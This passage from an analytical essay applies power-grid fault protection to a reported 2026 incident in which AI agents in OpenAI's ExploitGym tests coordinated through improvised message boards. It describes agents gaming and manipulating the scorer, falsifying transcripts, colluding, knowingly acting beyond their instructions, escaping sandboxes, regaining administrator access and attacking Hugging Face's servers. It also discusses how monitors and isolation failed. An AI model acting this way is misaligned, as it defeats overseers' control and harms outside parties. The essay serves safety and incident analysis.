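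OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, so both statements can be true only if the monitors read a record other than those transcripts. Whether tampering can affect the logs matters for any safeguard that, like Airlock, uses them to trace faults.

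The agents made little effort to falsify their reasoning and often described openly in it what they were doing. This reasoning may be the most useful signal in the case. OpenAI says that the monitor it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate comes from a test in hindsight on a known incident, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate.

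Even with perfect records, it would be hard to say which agent was faulty, because agents adopted goals from one another. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 joined to get information about the scorer, 25 to follow an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 to help the others. Some agents were counted under more than one motive. Some deliberately put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest. Many noted that the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway. METR describes one that refused.

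Failure attribution means finding the earliest decisive mistake, and this case may not have one. If the founder of the main board had never posted, agents would still have had another board, which had been active for about five hours. Two agents also seem to have invented private mailboxes independently, a few hours apart. Pausing any one of the 700 attackers would not have stopped the others.

The closest thing to a single source was outside the agents, in the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Withdrawing the broken tasks would have interrupted the fault closer to its source than stopping any agent, and would have sacrificed almost no useful work.

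METR's analysis had a weakness that designers of backups should recognise. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack used. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reviewing. METR saw no case of them lying but is not confident that it would have noticed. Its counts are therefore estimates, and it expects its count of falsified transcripts to be too low. This caution seems justified, because such models often blame the wrong agent.

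### Reacting to a checker that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the answers that the scorer expected. They could have passed by submitting them, but held back because they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a checker would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not installed such a checker. METR estimates that efforts to get round the supposed checker, or otherwise influence the scoring, made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack.

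Unlike the Chinese traders of 2016, who were reacting to a rule in force, these agents organised themselves around a safeguard they had inferred from a description. Keeping a limit secret may therefore not stop agents from adapting, since they can adapt to whatever limit they think is there.

Under the definitions used for relay grading, this was an adversarial disturbance with respect to the scorer. It is less clear whether it was adversarial towards people. In the cases METR examined, agents that tampered with transcripts always gave the automatic scorer as their reason, and OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to mislead human reviewers.

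OpenAI describes a related change in a post about a new model that can work on one objective for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a limit, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. In the ExploitGym tests, agents were also more likely to end up on the message board the longer OpenAI let them work, so capping run length would probably have reduced the number of participants.

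The agents built some coordination of their own, including waiting times. In one team, only one agent was allowed to change a shared file. When that agent went silent, another agent checked how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and then took over. This was a backup with a grading margin, and it worked. In another case, an agent announced a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None of them answered in time, so it went ahead.

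### What each stop achieved

OpenAI's decisions can be read as trips at different levels, although people made them over hours or days.

| Date in 2026 | Level | Work that stopped | Did the disturbance return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | None | Nothing | It continued until the service failed on 4 July |
| 5 to 7 July | Shared service | The package service until 6 July, and some tests until 7 July | Yes, by 8 July |
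| 19 to 20 July | Run | Active ExploitGym runs, then all new ones | Not in ExploitGym, which stayed disabled |
| From 20 July | Shared service | Outside network access for the research environment, then the package service itself | Not through that service, which OpenAI removed |
| 23 to 29 July | Model | All work with the research model, its family and models derived from it | OpenAI found one more version to shut down on 29 July |
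| August (announcement) | Company | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Yes, a research model gained limited internet access in September |
| 20 September to 1 October | Company | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | No report of it by 24 October, outside OpenAI's own tests |

The stop on 5 July cut off every user of the shared service instead of isolating the smallest zone first, and it left the unsolvable tasks and the model's habits in place. Restarting the tests on 7 July was like a recloser closing on to a fault that has not cleared, except that a recloser would have measured the current and opened again. Nobody recognised that the disturbance was back until 19 July, eleven days after the new channel appeared.

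The stop on 19 July was also slow. Five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first action against the runs, and in that time agents took control of one of the machines the service ran on. Agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. The fault persisted in this stored material after the agents that caused it were gone, so responders could not clear it just by ending runs. They also had to remove accounts, disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and begin rebuilding the affected systems.

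Stopping the research model caused relatively little disruption because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it. Customers kept their service throughout. The later stops were selective in that sense, although the network restrictions of 20 July affected every workload in the research environment.

The company-wide pauses were much more disruptive. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause announced in August covered only some aspects of training, and smaller runs and evaluations continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding results. The largest planned run was still on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI writes that its new security standards caused great cost and delays to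 its research.

OpenAI's September training pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI made this public on 23 October.

Both pauses resembled repair outages more than trips. The July runs had ended long before the August announcement, and OpenAI says that it had contained the September incident and used the pause to strengthen its defences. A utility that takes a line out of service to replace a faulty relay also loses healthy capacity, but that is not a failure of selectivity. The pauses do show how disruptive it is to discover only after an incident that the narrower safeguards were inadequate.

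OpenAI has since adopted something close to a grading margin. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. For serious alerts, on-call teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought it needed to be stopped. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the on-call teams do not respond.

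A one-hour delay is probably short enough to interrupt an attack like this one, which took more than eleven hours to get from the first data leak to the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. But it is too long to stop a message before other agents can read it. In the main board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, so about 400 would get through in an hour.

### Would ordinary isolation and an earlier stop have been enough?

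One could read the whole incident as a security failure with little bearing on selectivity. Many research workloads shared one credential for one service. Staff saw the agents' notes in May and again on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

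The 90% participation rate describes agents in an unusually permissive test and should not be applied to agents that customers use. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and METR thinks those filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, models running with the instructions and tools of its commercial products compromised infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI knew which behaviour to look for in these experiments, so the reduction may be smaller for a new kind of misbehaviour.

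Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have prevented the shared service's outage a week later. But OpenAI did stop and rebuild that service on 5 and 6 July, and agents had a new channel about a day after the tests resumed. Another stop of the same kind would probably have ended the same way, which weakens the case for stopping earlier. The responders in June knew about the message board, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand why it mattered, so they repaired the damage from the intrusion and reopened the channel. If they had removed the service and denied outside access on 6 July instead of 20 July, they might well have prevented the attack.

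Isolation is also hard to achieve. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and "found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries". OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reports that it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

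Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, so the behaviour is probably not unique to OpenAI, but there is no comparable public account of how another laboratory's stops worked. Outside investigators also depend on the laboratory's cooperation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that it remains committed to outside evaluators.

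If isolation held, selectivity would be easy for tests like ExploitGym, whose agents have no reason to communicate. Each run would be its own zone and could be stopped without affecting the others. But OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams through an official messaging tool, and it believes that the improvised channels grew out of that training. Agents that have to cooperate need to receive each other's messages, so isolation can at best separate the team from everything else, and an error can still spread within the team.
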